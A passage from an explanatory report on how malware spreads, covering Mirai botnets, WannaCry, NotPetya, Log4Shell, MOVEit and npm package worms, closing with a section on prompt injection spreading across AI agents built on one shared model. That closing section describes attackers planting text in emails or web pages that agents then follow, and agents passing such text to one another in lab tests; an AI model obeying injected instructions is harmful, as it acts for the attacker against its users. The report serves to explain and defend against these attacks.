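Mirai's code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, three weeks before the attack on Dyn. KrebsOnSecurity predicted a flood of new botnets. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, and the group that attacked Dyn was not the original one. They also found 48 new sets of logins, which operators had changed to reach other devices.

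The publication of Mirai's source code removed most of the work of building such a botnet. Because others could now use the code, arresting Mirai's creators, who later pleaded guilty, could not end the attacks.

Censys describes two descendants of Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf, that set records for attack traffic in late 2025. Aisuru, first identified in 2024, infects routers and recorders and keeps adding exploits for newly found firmware flaws. Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru, targets Android devices that expose a debugging service to the network. It reaches them through residential proxies, which route other people's traffic through home connections, so it can reach devices that outsiders cannot contact directly.

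US authorities took down control servers for both botnets in March 2026. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's reported server addresses stayed active, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation. Volunteers submit these reports, so part of the increase may reflect closer attention. Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia, which helped with the takedown, reports that the number of devices attacking each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. The takedown left the vulnerable devices online for other operators to use.

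### Rules against default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, British law has required each consumer device that connects to the Internet to have its own password or let the owner choose one. Manufacturers may not use simple sequences or passwords that can be worked out from public information. In the diversity models, this makes each device a separate variant, so Mirai's list of 62 username and password pairs would infect almost no devices.

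The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring products to be secure in their default settings and manufacturers to provide security updates, but its main obligations do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, a 2020 law led to security standards for devices the federal government buys, while a labelling scheme for consumer products is voluntary.

There is no good evidence yet that the British rule has reduced infections, and a large effect by now would be surprising. The rule covers new products, and old ones can stay in use for years. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, about three-quarters of the old ones will still be in use after two and a half years. Britain was also not among the ten countries with the most infections in September 2016, when Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 percent of infections. The rule could help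 those countries only if manufacturers made the same change to the products they sell there.

In 2026 Censys still found 117,000 login pages for one type of home fibre router open to the Internet. Censys takes this as a sign that many owners never changed the factory settings, but a visible login page does not show whether the owner changed the password.

Unique passwords also do not protect against flaws like the one in the November 2016 routers, or against flaws in old software inside new products. In July 2026, more than 500,000 hosts were still running Boa, a web server discontinued in 2005. Boa often comes in the software kit that chip makers supply with their chips, so a device manufacturer may not know that its product contains Boa. Owners generally cannot replace it, because the manufacturer supplies the firmware as a single signed file and never releases a new one for discontinued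 products.

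## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Most owners of the cameras and recorders that Mirai infected had no update to install, but an update for Windows had been available for almost two months when the WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017, and for more than three months when NotPetya followed on 27 June. Both worms used the same exploit and made data on their victims' disks unreadable. WannaCry spread across the Internet to computers that lacked the patch, while NotPetya spread mainly inside organisations, where it also used stolen passwords to take over patched computers.

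### An exploit leaked a month after the patch

The flaw was in Server Message Block, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit for the flaw called EternalBlue, which gave an attacker control of a computer without any action by its user. Halstead and Righetti report that the agency kept its tools secret for at least five years.

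Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. According to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, the update did not credit anyone with finding the flaw, although Microsoft's updates nearly always did. Exactly one month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of NSA tools, including EternalBlue and a back door called DoublePulsar.

Two of the most damaging worms on record appeared within eleven weeks of the leak, after years in which major worms had been rare. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment that supports their view that exploits are the main obstacle. But they attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, and no lone hacker or criminal gang used the published exploit for a comparable worm. Even with the exploit available, the remaining steps may have been too hard for hackers and gangs. They also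 had only about three months before patching would have made an attack ineffective, and some may not have wanted to try.

### How one domain name stopped WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It searched for victims at random Internet addresses, as Code Red had done. It infected unpatched machines directly connected to the Internet and, once inside an organisation, spread to the machines behind the firewall (Rapid7, 2017).

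Before doing any of this, each new copy tried to contact a web domain that nobody had registered, and shut down if the connection succeeded. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he found the domain name in a sample of the worm and registered it, as he routinely did with thousands of such domains a year to count infected machines. A colleague first told him, wrongly, that this had set off the encryption. Hutchins then ran the sample once with the domain reachable and once without, and confirmed that registering it had stopped the worm.

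Hutchins believes that the worm's creators wanted to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests for any domain, registered or not. A reply from an unregistered domain would have shown that somebody was studying the worm. Once the domain was registered, every new copy that could reach it behaved as if it were in a test system.

The worm began to spread at about 08:00 UTC. Halstead and Righetti say the domain was registered seven hours later, in the late afternoon in Britain. Official accounts say a researcher activated the "kill switch" that evening, which is when Hutchins learned what registering the domain had done.

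Registering the domain made each new copy of the worm shut down at once without infecting other computers, so the outbreak could continue only from hosts that already had an active copy. Those copies did not check the domain again until the computer restarted, but they stopped scanning after 24 hours even without a restart. In an epidemic model, the registration did not change N, because the vulnerable computers still had the flaw.

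The worm should therefore have disappeared within about a day, but Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports new infections two weeks later. The company, which employed Hutchins, suggests that some firewall operators and Internet providers had blocked the domain because they took it for part of the attack. Copies behind these blocks could not reach the domain, so they kept encrypting files and spreading. Attackers also tried to knock the domain offline with floods of traffic, the first from a Mirai botnet.

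### How many computers did WannaCry infect?

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | Computers affected, in most early reports |
| 416,989 | Connections to the domain by 19 May, excluding web browsers |
| 727,000 | Addresses of probable victims over about two weeks |
| 2 to 3 million | Kryptos Logic's estimate of computers that the worm entered without encrypting their files |
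| 14 to 16 million | Its estimate of infections and reinfections that the domain made harmless |

The second figure comes from MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) and the last three from Kryptos Logic, which thinks the first also came from its records. A computer appeared in those records only if its copy of the worm had reached the domain, and such a copy shut itself down. If Kryptos Logic is right, the best-known count of WannaCry's victims consists largely of computers that escaped encryption. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, made this point in a press release on Newswise.

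Kryptos Logic separately estimates that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand computers before the domain went live. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Hutchins told TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 systems were connecting when he registered the domain, and 200,000 within an hour. If most of these were new victims of already infected hosts, and each infected host compromises K others an hour, there must have been about 200,000/K infected hosts. With the doubling time of 1.2 hours that Halstead and Righetti use, K is 0.58 and the result is about 350,000. With Code Red's K of 1.8, it is about 110,000. Some of the connections would have come from restarted computers or curious people, which would make both results too high.

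The doubling time of 1.2 hours is doubtful, because a worm that starts on one host and doubles at that rate reaches only about 60 hosts in seven hours. To reach the 230,000 infections that Halstead and Righetti assume for that period, WannaCry would have had to start on about 4,000 hosts or double every 24 minutes, which is close to Code Red's speed. Perhaps the 1.2-hour figure describes only part of the outbreak.

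### Windows 7 instead of Windows XP

Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* reports that 98 percent of the infected machines ran Windows 7, according to the security company Kaspersky Lab. Press reports had at first blamed Windows XP, which also had the flaw WannaCry exploited. Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014 and did not patch the flaw there until just after the outbreak began. But Kaspersky saw fewer than a dozen cases on XP, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, and most of those were probably researchers infecting their own machines.

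These figures cover only computers with Kaspersky's software. Ars Technica cites another company, BitSight, which put Windows 7's share of infected computers at 67 percent. TechRadar's *WannaCry hit Windows 7 systems hardest, new research shows* reports that 48.5 percent of desktop computers ran Windows 7 at the time, well below even the lower figure.

Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry in a small network. The worm's exploit infected a Windows 7 machine after several attempts, but it failed to infect one version of XP and crashed another. The worm could encrypt files on XP if somebody ran it by hand. The company concluded that XP contributed little to the spread, though WannaCry may have caused many unexplained crashes.

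The XP machines had the flaw but could not pass the worm on, much like the Sun workstations whose finger service the Morris worm crashed. A count of vulnerable computers would therefore have overstated N. The exploit also failed on Windows 10, so differences between versions gave some protection even though one company's operating system dominated. That protection was limited because nearly half of all desktops ran the version on which the exploit worked best. In the simple diversity model, a variant with a 48.5 percent share falls below the epidemic threshold only if R in a uniform population is below about 2.

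### The English health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The worm locked staff out of computers at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or depended on data from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

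NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. The malware infected 1,220 diagnostic devices such as scanners, about 1 percent of the total, not counting devices that staff had disconnected to protect them.

More than 90 percent of NHS devices ran Windows 7, and about 5 percent ran XP. Most of the infected devices were unpatched Windows 7 machines. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had asked trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

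The National Audit Office notes that a properly managed firewall would have kept the worm out even if a trust had installed no patches. Once inside, the worm could spread automatically through file sharing, and organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, compared with the 17 expected by chance. This is weak evidence for spread inside networks, because a large trust also has more computers that might be exposed to the Internet.

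Some trusts told the auditors that growing through mergers had left them running many versions of Windows, some of them no longer supported, and that this was a challenge. This is a practical example of Spafford's objection to diversity, since a trust that struggles to maintain several versions may leave some unpatched.

Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England believes the worm reached these regions earlier in the day, before the domain went live, and does not think security was worse there.

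### NotPetya and the Ukrainian tax program

NotPetya was designed to destroy data, although it displayed a ransom demand. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes the worm to Russian military intelligence and notes that it kept no record of the keys needed to restore the files. The attackers had planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to report their taxes, and they distributed the worm through the program's updates.

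The infection of M.E.Doc's users was what epidemiologists call a common-source outbreak. In such an outbreak, as when customers of one restaurant get food poisoning, many people fall ill at about the same time without having to infect one another. Kryptos Logic's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) describes an enormous burst of traffic within an hour. The company thought an attack through M.E.Doc could explain it.

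Companies based outside Ukraine were also exposed. Halstead and Righetti mention that the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. NotPetya spread from there through Maersk's network and nearly wiped all of its data. One backup server in Ghana, which held the records the company needed to rebuild its network, survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

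Nobody knows how many computers NotPetya infected. The usual estimate for Ukraine is 500,000, which an anonymous expert extrapolated from companies he had helped. A Ukrainian official said that about 10 percent of the country's computers failed, which would match that estimate only if Ukraine had about 5 million computers. Another estimate puts three-quarters of all infections in Ukraine, which, combined with the 500,000 figure, implies about 670,000 worldwide.

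### Why patched computers fell too

Inside a network, NotPetya could use EternalBlue to infect computers without the patch. It also collected user names and passwords from the memory of each infected computer. With an administrator's credentials, it could log in to other machines and run itself there using Windows' remote management tools. The patch did not prevent this, because the logins were valid.

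Analysts disagreed about the order of these steps. Palo Alto Networks describes the exploit as the last resort, while Sophos says the worm turned to stolen logins when the exploit failed. Either way, only one route had to succeed, as with Nimda. When NotPetya ran on a server that assigned network addresses, it could also read the list of computers connected to that server, according to Fox-IT's *Liveblog* (2017). With that list, it did not have to waste attempts on unused addresses.

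Organisations usually manage their computers centrally, so one administrator account may work on thousands of them. This uniform administration is a form of host homogeneity that a list of installed software would not show. The machines can run different versions of Windows and be fully patched, yet all accept the same account.

Suppose a company has 1,000 PCs, of which 50 lack the patch, and NotPetya infects all 50 with the exploit. Each PC has a 2 percent chance of holding in memory an administrator's password that works throughout the company. The chance that the worm finds such a password on those 50 PCs is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent, and it can then take over all 1,000. On average, the worm infects about 650 PCs.

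If the company patches another 40 PCs, only ten remain unpatched and the chance falls to 18 percent. Patching makes the worm less likely to find a password, but it does not reduce the damage once the worm has one. Even with every PC patched, the worm could find a password on the computer where M.E.Doc had installed it.

Suppose the company leaves the 50 PCs unpatched but divides its network into ten groups of 100, each with a separate administrator account. A stolen administrator password gives access to only one group. If each group has five unpatched PCs, the average number infected falls from 650 to about 140. The accounts act like software variants in the diversity model, but no PC has to run different software.

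The calculation assumes that no administrator uses the same password for two groups. Separate accounts also mean more work for staff. Fox-IT and RiskAnalytics (2017) pointed to a related weakness, that many ordinary users had administrator rights on their own machines. Fox-IT advised companies to limit such accounts.

Halstead and Righetti list a Ukrainian bank that lost 90 percent of its computers to NotPetya, the Ukrainian post office, which lost 70 percent, and an American hospital network where the worm infected every Windows machine. These are among the worst cases, so they do not show what happened to a typical victim. WannaCry caused similar losses at the telecoms company Telefónica, where it reportedly infected 90 percent of the computers.

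Newer software gave some protection. Microsoft claimed that Windows 10 "either fully prevented or mitigated" NotPetya, but this does not show how many Windows 10 machines the worm damaged.

### The two outbreaks compared

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into an organisation | Random Internet scanning | Updates to M.E.Doc |
| Spread inside it | Exploit | Exploit and stolen logins |
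| Computers at risk inside | Unpatched, mostly Windows 7 | Unpatched, or open to a stolen account |
| What owners had in common | Windows version and missing patch | Accounting program and shared administrator accounts |

WannaCry's spread on the open Internet fits the random-mixing model fairly well. As with Code Red, its speed and reach depended on homogeneity in the usual sense, meaning the number of exposed, unpatched computers running a version of Windows on which the exploit worked.

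NotPetya does not fit a model with a single host population. It had no mechanism for searching the Internet, and MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) stresses that its exploits worked only across a local network. Within a company, the outbreak was contagion. Each infected computer helped to infect others, so K was high. Between companies, K was close to zero, except across any private links between their networks. Across companies, the outbreak was mostly parallel mass exploitation, in which the attackers used one supplier to enter many companies and few of those companies helped to infect others.

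The customer list of one program thus limited NotPetya's reach. Halstead and Righetti argue that NotPetya could have caused far more damage worldwide if it had also used EternalBlue to spread between networks, as WannaCry did.

### Losses at Maersk, Merck and their customers

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and news reports for large listed firms that NotPetya had hit, leaving out firms in Ukraine and Russia. They found eight with reported costs and usable records of customers and suppliers:

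| Company | Reported cost | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.7% |
| FedEx | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Mondelez | $180 million | 0.3% |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | 0.5% |
| Nuance | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | 0.6% |
| WPP | $15 million | 0.04% |

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile, its staff did much of the work by hand, and the volume of goods it handled fell by only 20 percent. The drug company Merck had to stop some production and could not fill orders for certain vaccines.

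The advertising group WPP lost much less for its size than any of the others. Crosignani and colleagues say this was partly because WPP had never fully integrated its computer systems. The example with ten administrator accounts would predict a smaller loss for such a company, but WPP is only one case, and an advertising agency may also find it easier than a factory or a port to work without its computers.

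The eight companies lost about $1.8 billion in total. Crosignani and colleagues estimated the effect on the companies' customers by comparing their profits with those of similar firms in the same country and industry that did not buy from the eight. The difference was $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. They found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers.

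The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. A customer could therefore suffer from NotPetya even if none of its own computers were infected, and having alternative suppliers protected it better than running diverse software would have.

The $7.3 billion figure is uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reports the result of the study's first version, which a revision a year later cut by half. The revised figure may still be too high, because Halstead and Righetti note that a loss to one firm may be a gain to a rival and that some sales were only postponed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments.

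### What the worms cost, and what they might have cost

In a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti conclude that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage and WannaCry about $1 billion. They consider $3 billion to $10 billion plausible for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

The figure for NotPetya is based mainly on work by Crosignani and colleagues. A second method takes a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output and scales the cost per computer to incomes in other countries. This gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust this estimate less because nobody can check the minister's figure.

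The WannaCry estimate is extrapolated from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. A government estimate for the NHS was £92 million, 15 times as much, so the starting point is very uncertain. The upper limit of $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. But that figure divides a damage estimate that excludes Ukraine by an infection count that includes it. Counting only the quarter of infections outside Ukraine would raise the cost per infection to about $60,000 and the limit to about $14 billion. The total could also be lower, because many of WannaCry's 230,000 counted victims may never have lost any files. An estimate of a few billion dollars at most still seems reasonable, but $4 billion is not a firm upper limit.

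Halstead and Righetti also estimated the damage that the worst versions of these worms could have done in 2017, and settled on about $100 billion. One of their calculations gives a cost of trillions of dollars. It removes WannaCry's domain check and assumes that none of the roughly 400 million PCs running Windows 8 or earlier had the patch. If infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours, the worm would reach all of them about 13 hours after the actual outbreak stopped.

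They reject that result as too high. In the logistic model, only half of the 400 million computers would be infected after 13 hours, and by then owners would have started disconnecting their machines. Costs would also grow more slowly than infections, because a company may have to stop work after losing only a tenth of its computers. However, assuming a constant doubling time pushes the result down, because WannaCry infections would have doubled faster than they did if there had been so many more vulnerable computers to find.

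They give more weight to scenarios from Lloyd's, the insurance market, in which a worm encrypts between about 30 million and 73 million computers, with estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. The scenarios assume that a typical infected company loses about 15 percent of its machines, a far smaller share than NotPetya's worst-hit victims lost.

Published loss estimates for several older worms are higher than those for either 2017 outbreak. They include $65 billion for SoBig (2003) and $67 billion for MyDoom (2004), both email worms. Halstead and Righetti doubt these numbers because none comes with a calculation. Estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at one congressional hearing in 2003. Many of the largest figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and stood to gain from publicity. Its data imply that annual damage from major attacks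 grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found growth of 60 percent. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. In that case, NotPetya, at about $10 billion, was probably the most expensive worm so far.

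## Mass exploitation without a worm, 2021 to 2025

NotPetya reached different companies mostly through parallel exploitation, and some of the largest attacks of the following years relied on it almost entirely. In December 2021, attackers around the world exploited a flaw in Log4j, a component of many Java programs, and in May 2023 one criminal gang exploited a flaw in the file transfer program MOVEit. A major worm did appear in 2025, but it spread through the accounts of programmers who publish software and did not scan for hosts.

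### One test and two growth laws

An attack is contagious if a compromised target raises the rate at which the attack compromises others, whether by searching for new victims, passing on the malicious program or exposing passwords that open other systems. If disconnecting every victim would not slow the attack, it is parallel. An attack can be contagious even if the program does not copy itself automatically, as when a botnet operator orders captured devices to look for more.

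The two kinds of attack grow differently. If I is the number of compromised hosts, contagion begins with dI/dt = KI, so I grows exponentially. In a parallel attack

dI/dt = c

where c is the number of hosts the attacker can compromise per hour. I then grows in a straight line, I = ct, until the attacker runs out of targets. Code Red's faulty first version also grew linearly, because its extra copies only retried old addresses.

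An attacker can compromise hosts directly and also have those hosts compromise others. Early in such an attack, the number of compromised hosts, I, grows at a rate of c + KI, where c is the attacker's contribution and KI is the victims'. The victims contribute more than the attacker once I is greater than c/K. If the attacker compromises 100 hosts an hour and K is 1.8 per hour, as in the fit to Code Red, this threshold is reached at 56 hosts.

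The table compares the two pure cases for Code Red's 359,000 hosts, with the worm starting on one host.

| Hours | Contagion, K = 1.8 per hour | Parallel attack, c = 100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100 |
| 2 | 37 | 200 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 6 | 43,000 | 600 |
| 8 | 299,000 | 800 |

For about the first three hours, the parallel attack has reached more hosts than the worm. But the worm reaches half of the hosts in about 7 hours, while the parallel attack takes 75 days, by which time many owners would have installed a patch. At this pace, an attacker who wants hundreds of thousands of hosts needs a worm.

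### Scanning the whole Internet in 44 minutes

The comparison depends heavily on c, which increased. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) presented ZMap, a free program that let one ordinary server with a fast office connection check every public Internet address for a given service in about 44 minutes. It sent 1.4 million packets a second, as many as about 230,000 hosts infected with Code Red. The same scan would have taken at least two months with Nmap, the usual tool at the time.

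ZMap is fast partly because it keeps no record of the addresses it has tried. It goes through them in a scrambled order that, unlike random scanning, includes each one exactly once. It accepts any valid reply that arrives before the scan ends. It normally sends one packet to each address, which finds about 98 percent of listening hosts.

If Code Red's 359,000 hosts had been scattered evenly, one machine running ZMap would have found half of them in 22 minutes. This overstates c, because breaking into a host takes longer than finding it. A survey by Durumeric and colleagues is a better guide. They used one machine to find and exchange data with about 23 million encrypted web servers in under ten hours, or more than 2 million an hour. Even if an exploit took 100 times as long as this exchange, c would be over 20,000 an hour, and the 75 days would fall to less than nine hours.

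ZMap let anybody with a good connection scan every address without writing a scanner or taking over other people's computers. Such scans were already possible in 2003, when the fastest Slammer host that researchers observed could have covered every address once in about two days.

Attackers can exploit some flaws nearly as quickly as they can scan for them. In February 2013 Durumeric and colleagues found 3.4 million devices with known flaws in software for UPnP, which lets home devices find one another. The flaws came from shared libraries in 6,900 products from 1,500 vendors, and a single packet was enough to exploit them. The scan took less than two hours, and the researchers concluded that an attacker could have infected all the devices in about the same time.

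A scanner reaches only hosts that accept connections from the public Internet, however, so a worm still has the advantage behind a firewall.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is software that records what a program does, such as handling visits to a website. A feature added in 2013 made it interpret some of the text it recorded, and certain text made it fetch code from another computer and run it. An outsider could therefore take over a server by getting such text into its log. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, was easy to exploit and had a large vulnerable population, N. Google estimated that it affected 17,000 packages in the main public collection of Java software.

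An official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), found that an Alibaba engineer reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the volunteers who maintain Log4j released the fix. One company saw a surge of scanning within two hours, and five days later the network company Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts a second.

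In *Forecasting log4j worms*, magoo (2021) surveyed twelve security professionals, who gave an average probability of 66 percent that a worm would spread within 90 days. The definition was broad enough to include worms that relied on the attacker's own servers, but magoo later concluded that none had spread in that time.

Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, doubted that anybody would bother to write a worm for Log4Shell. In SecurityWeek's *Threat Groups Reportedly Working on Log4Shell Worm*, he points out that "you can spray the entire internet from one server". A worm takes time and skill to write, and attackers were racing against patches and each other. Programs also differ in what they log, so there was no standard way to exploit the flaw, and a worm would have needed a new technique to do better than scanning.

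The traffic also looked like parallel exploitation. *The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts from only 2,023 sources in two months at 1,024 monitored, unused addresses. On the two busiest days at the US monitor, one address in Russia sent 80 percent of the packets. A worm would have produced a growing number of sources. A host scanning at Code Red's speed would have tried one of the monitored addresses about every eight days, so a large and lasting population of infected hosts should have been visible.

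There may have been some contagion. Hiesgen and colleagues mention reports that the Mirai and Muhstik botnets were using the exploit within a day. This is hard to reconcile with magoo's verdict, unless the botnets' operators were attacking from central servers, much as the original Mirai relied on a loader. SecurityWeek's *Fewer-Than-Expected Log4j Attacks, but Mirai Joins the Fray* does not suggest that Mirai's use of the exploit made up for the shortage of other attacks.

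Nobody knows how many victims Log4Shell had. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no authoritative source for the number, and concluded, to its own surprise, that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. In Computer Weekly's *Nightmare Log4Shell scenario averted by prompt, professional action*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos credits quick work by security staff. One US government department alone spent 33,000 hours on that work. But the lack of a standard way to exploit the flaw would also have kept exploitation down, and without a count of victims it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

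Log4j had no customer list, and many organisations did not know which of their programs contained it. Owners had the same difficulty with the database engine that Slammer attacked. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### MOVEit and the victims of victims

Cl0p, the gang behind the MOVEit attack, exploited a flaw that the software's maker, Progress Software, did not know about. According to the FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), exploitation began on 27 May 2023. Progress issued a patch on 31 May. Cl0p stole data and threatened to publish it, and did not need to encrypt anything. Rapid7 (2023) found the same file name on several customers' systems and thought this could be the result of one attacker using one exploit on every exposed target.

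For rare software such as MOVEit, a list of targets and one server are better than a worm. Censys (2023) reported more than 3,000 exposed hosts running MOVEit, and Censys (2024) put the figure for early June 2023 at 2,600. To compromise 2,600 hosts in the four days before the patch, an attacker would have needed a c of only 27 per hour. A worm scanning at random at Code Red's speed would have had a K of 0.013 per hour and taken 25 days to infect half of them. It would also have attracted attention, which a thief would want to avoid while still copying files.

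Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counts 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million people as of June 2024. The organisations outnumber the exposed hosts, and the thieves took data from only "hundreds" of MOVEit installations. Many victims had never used the program. They had given data to a vendor, whose contractor had a subcontractor that used MOVEit. Such a chain fails the test for an epidemic, despite the resemblance, because none of these organisations helped Cl0p to attack the next.

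The victim count also rose long after the theft. In August 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) cited Emsisoft's figure of 597 victims, less than a quarter of the later total. These counts are based on when organisations disclosed the theft, not when it happened, so fitting an epidemic curve to them would be a mistake.

An earlier Cl0p campaign, against the file transfer program GoAnywhere, affected about 130 victims in ten days. The FBI and CISA report no sign that the gang moved from those servers into the rest of the victims' networks.

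### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers failed because the security company CrowdStrike had sent its customers a faulty software update, not because of an attack. The failures had a common source, like the first NotPetya infections, but the fault did not spread between computers and nobody chose targets, so neither K nor c describes them. Every computer that received the update was at risk immediately.

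Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that this was under 1 percent of Windows devices. Roughly the same number used Microsoft's tool to remove Blaster. Blaster's victims were largely home and office PCs, whereas CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services, as Microsoft noted in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's software ran on a small share of all computers, but it was common enough among airlines and similar businesses for one mistake to disrupt many of them on the same day.

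### Shai-Hulud, a worm in a package registry

JavaScript programmers download ready-made components, called packages, from a registry called npm. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading there. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to release infected versions of the packages the programmer maintained. People who installed those could then spread the worm further.

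This npm worm passes the test for contagion. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, briefly including some from CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500. These counts are a poor basis for estimating K because the worm spreads between publishers' accounts, and a single account may control dozens of packages.

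For such a worm, R0 counts publishers instead of hosts. Suppose people install a publisher's infected packages 200 times an hour, one installation in 100 exposes another publisher's key, and the packages stay available for five hours. R0 is then 200 × 0.01 × 5, or 10. The registry would have to remove the packages within 30 minutes to lower R0 to 1. The other 99 installations do not spread the worm, but the owners of those computers may still have their passwords stolen.

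Publishers of popular packages are the hubs of this network. The ChainDrop outbreak of August 2026 began with the accounts behind some widely used packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave very different counts on the same day, perhaps because the counts covered different things or were made at different times. Two billion is the number of times the packages are normally installed each month. Far fewer people must have installed an infected version, since such versions are usually available only briefly.

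TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* reports that after the first outbreak, npm removed the infected packages and required two-factor authentication for some kinds of publishing. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes later versions that also steal the short-lived keys that automated publishing systems use. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm returned in four releases in September 2026, after a 111-day gap.

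Cleanup can also be difficult. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that used their own infected packages internally, so a rebuilt system could catch the worm again. Antipov's *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026) reports that when the worm got into the official package of the software company Tensorlake in October 2026, revoking a stolen key could trigger the destruction of files. Staff therefore had a reason to stop the malicious program before revoking the key, but any delay gave the worm more time to publish infected packages.

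### Matching the defence to the pattern

When an attack spreads from victim to victim, isolating and cleaning those already infected protects everyone else because it reduces R0. In the table for 359,000 hosts, stopping the worm after four hours instead of eight prevents almost 298,000 infections. For a package worm, isolation means removing infected releases, revoking stolen keys and rebuilding from clean copies.

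Cleaning the victims of a parallel attack helps only those victims. A patch or a firewall protects the remaining targets. The number of victims is c multiplied by the time until owners act, so acting twice as fast halves it. At 100 hosts an hour, stopping after four hours instead of eight spares only 400 hosts. Blocking the attacker's address can also work for a while when one address sends most of the traffic, as in December 2021, but an attacker can rent another server. The MOVEit patch came too late for many users because the theft had begun four days earlier, but Insurance Journal quotes a CISA official as saying that many organisations had installed it in time.

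The best protection against a faulty central update is to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 percent of the affected computers and checked whether they kept working, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, Microsoft called for "safe deployment" and preparation for disasters, according to TechTarget.

Staged release conflicts with fast patching. A company that waits three days before installing any new version will avoid most infected packages and faulty updates, because somebody else will usually have found the problem by then. But it will also be open to attack for three extra days whenever the new version fixes a flaw, and scanning for Log4Shell surged within two hours. One compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install fixes for flaws under attack immediately, starting with a small group of machines. The supplier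 must then say which updates are urgent, and an attacker who controls the supplier's account can label an infected version urgent.

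## Can a flaw in a shared AI model spread from one deployment to another? 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or messages so that it can act as well as answer. Text that misleads one agent will often mislead others built on the same model, so an attacker who finds such text can use it against many agents at once. In laboratory experiments since 2024, agents have also passed such text on to one another, as computers pass on a worm. There seems to be no public record of such an outbreak outside a test.

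### One prompt and many deployments

The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and other people's text in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates them.

Copies of a model are identical, so text that misleads one copy tends to mislead the rest. It may not work every time, because a model's output involves chance and each deployment adds its own instructions and tools. Some attacks also work on other models. Researchers usually cite *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) for prompts that transfer to closed models, which outsiders can use but not download.

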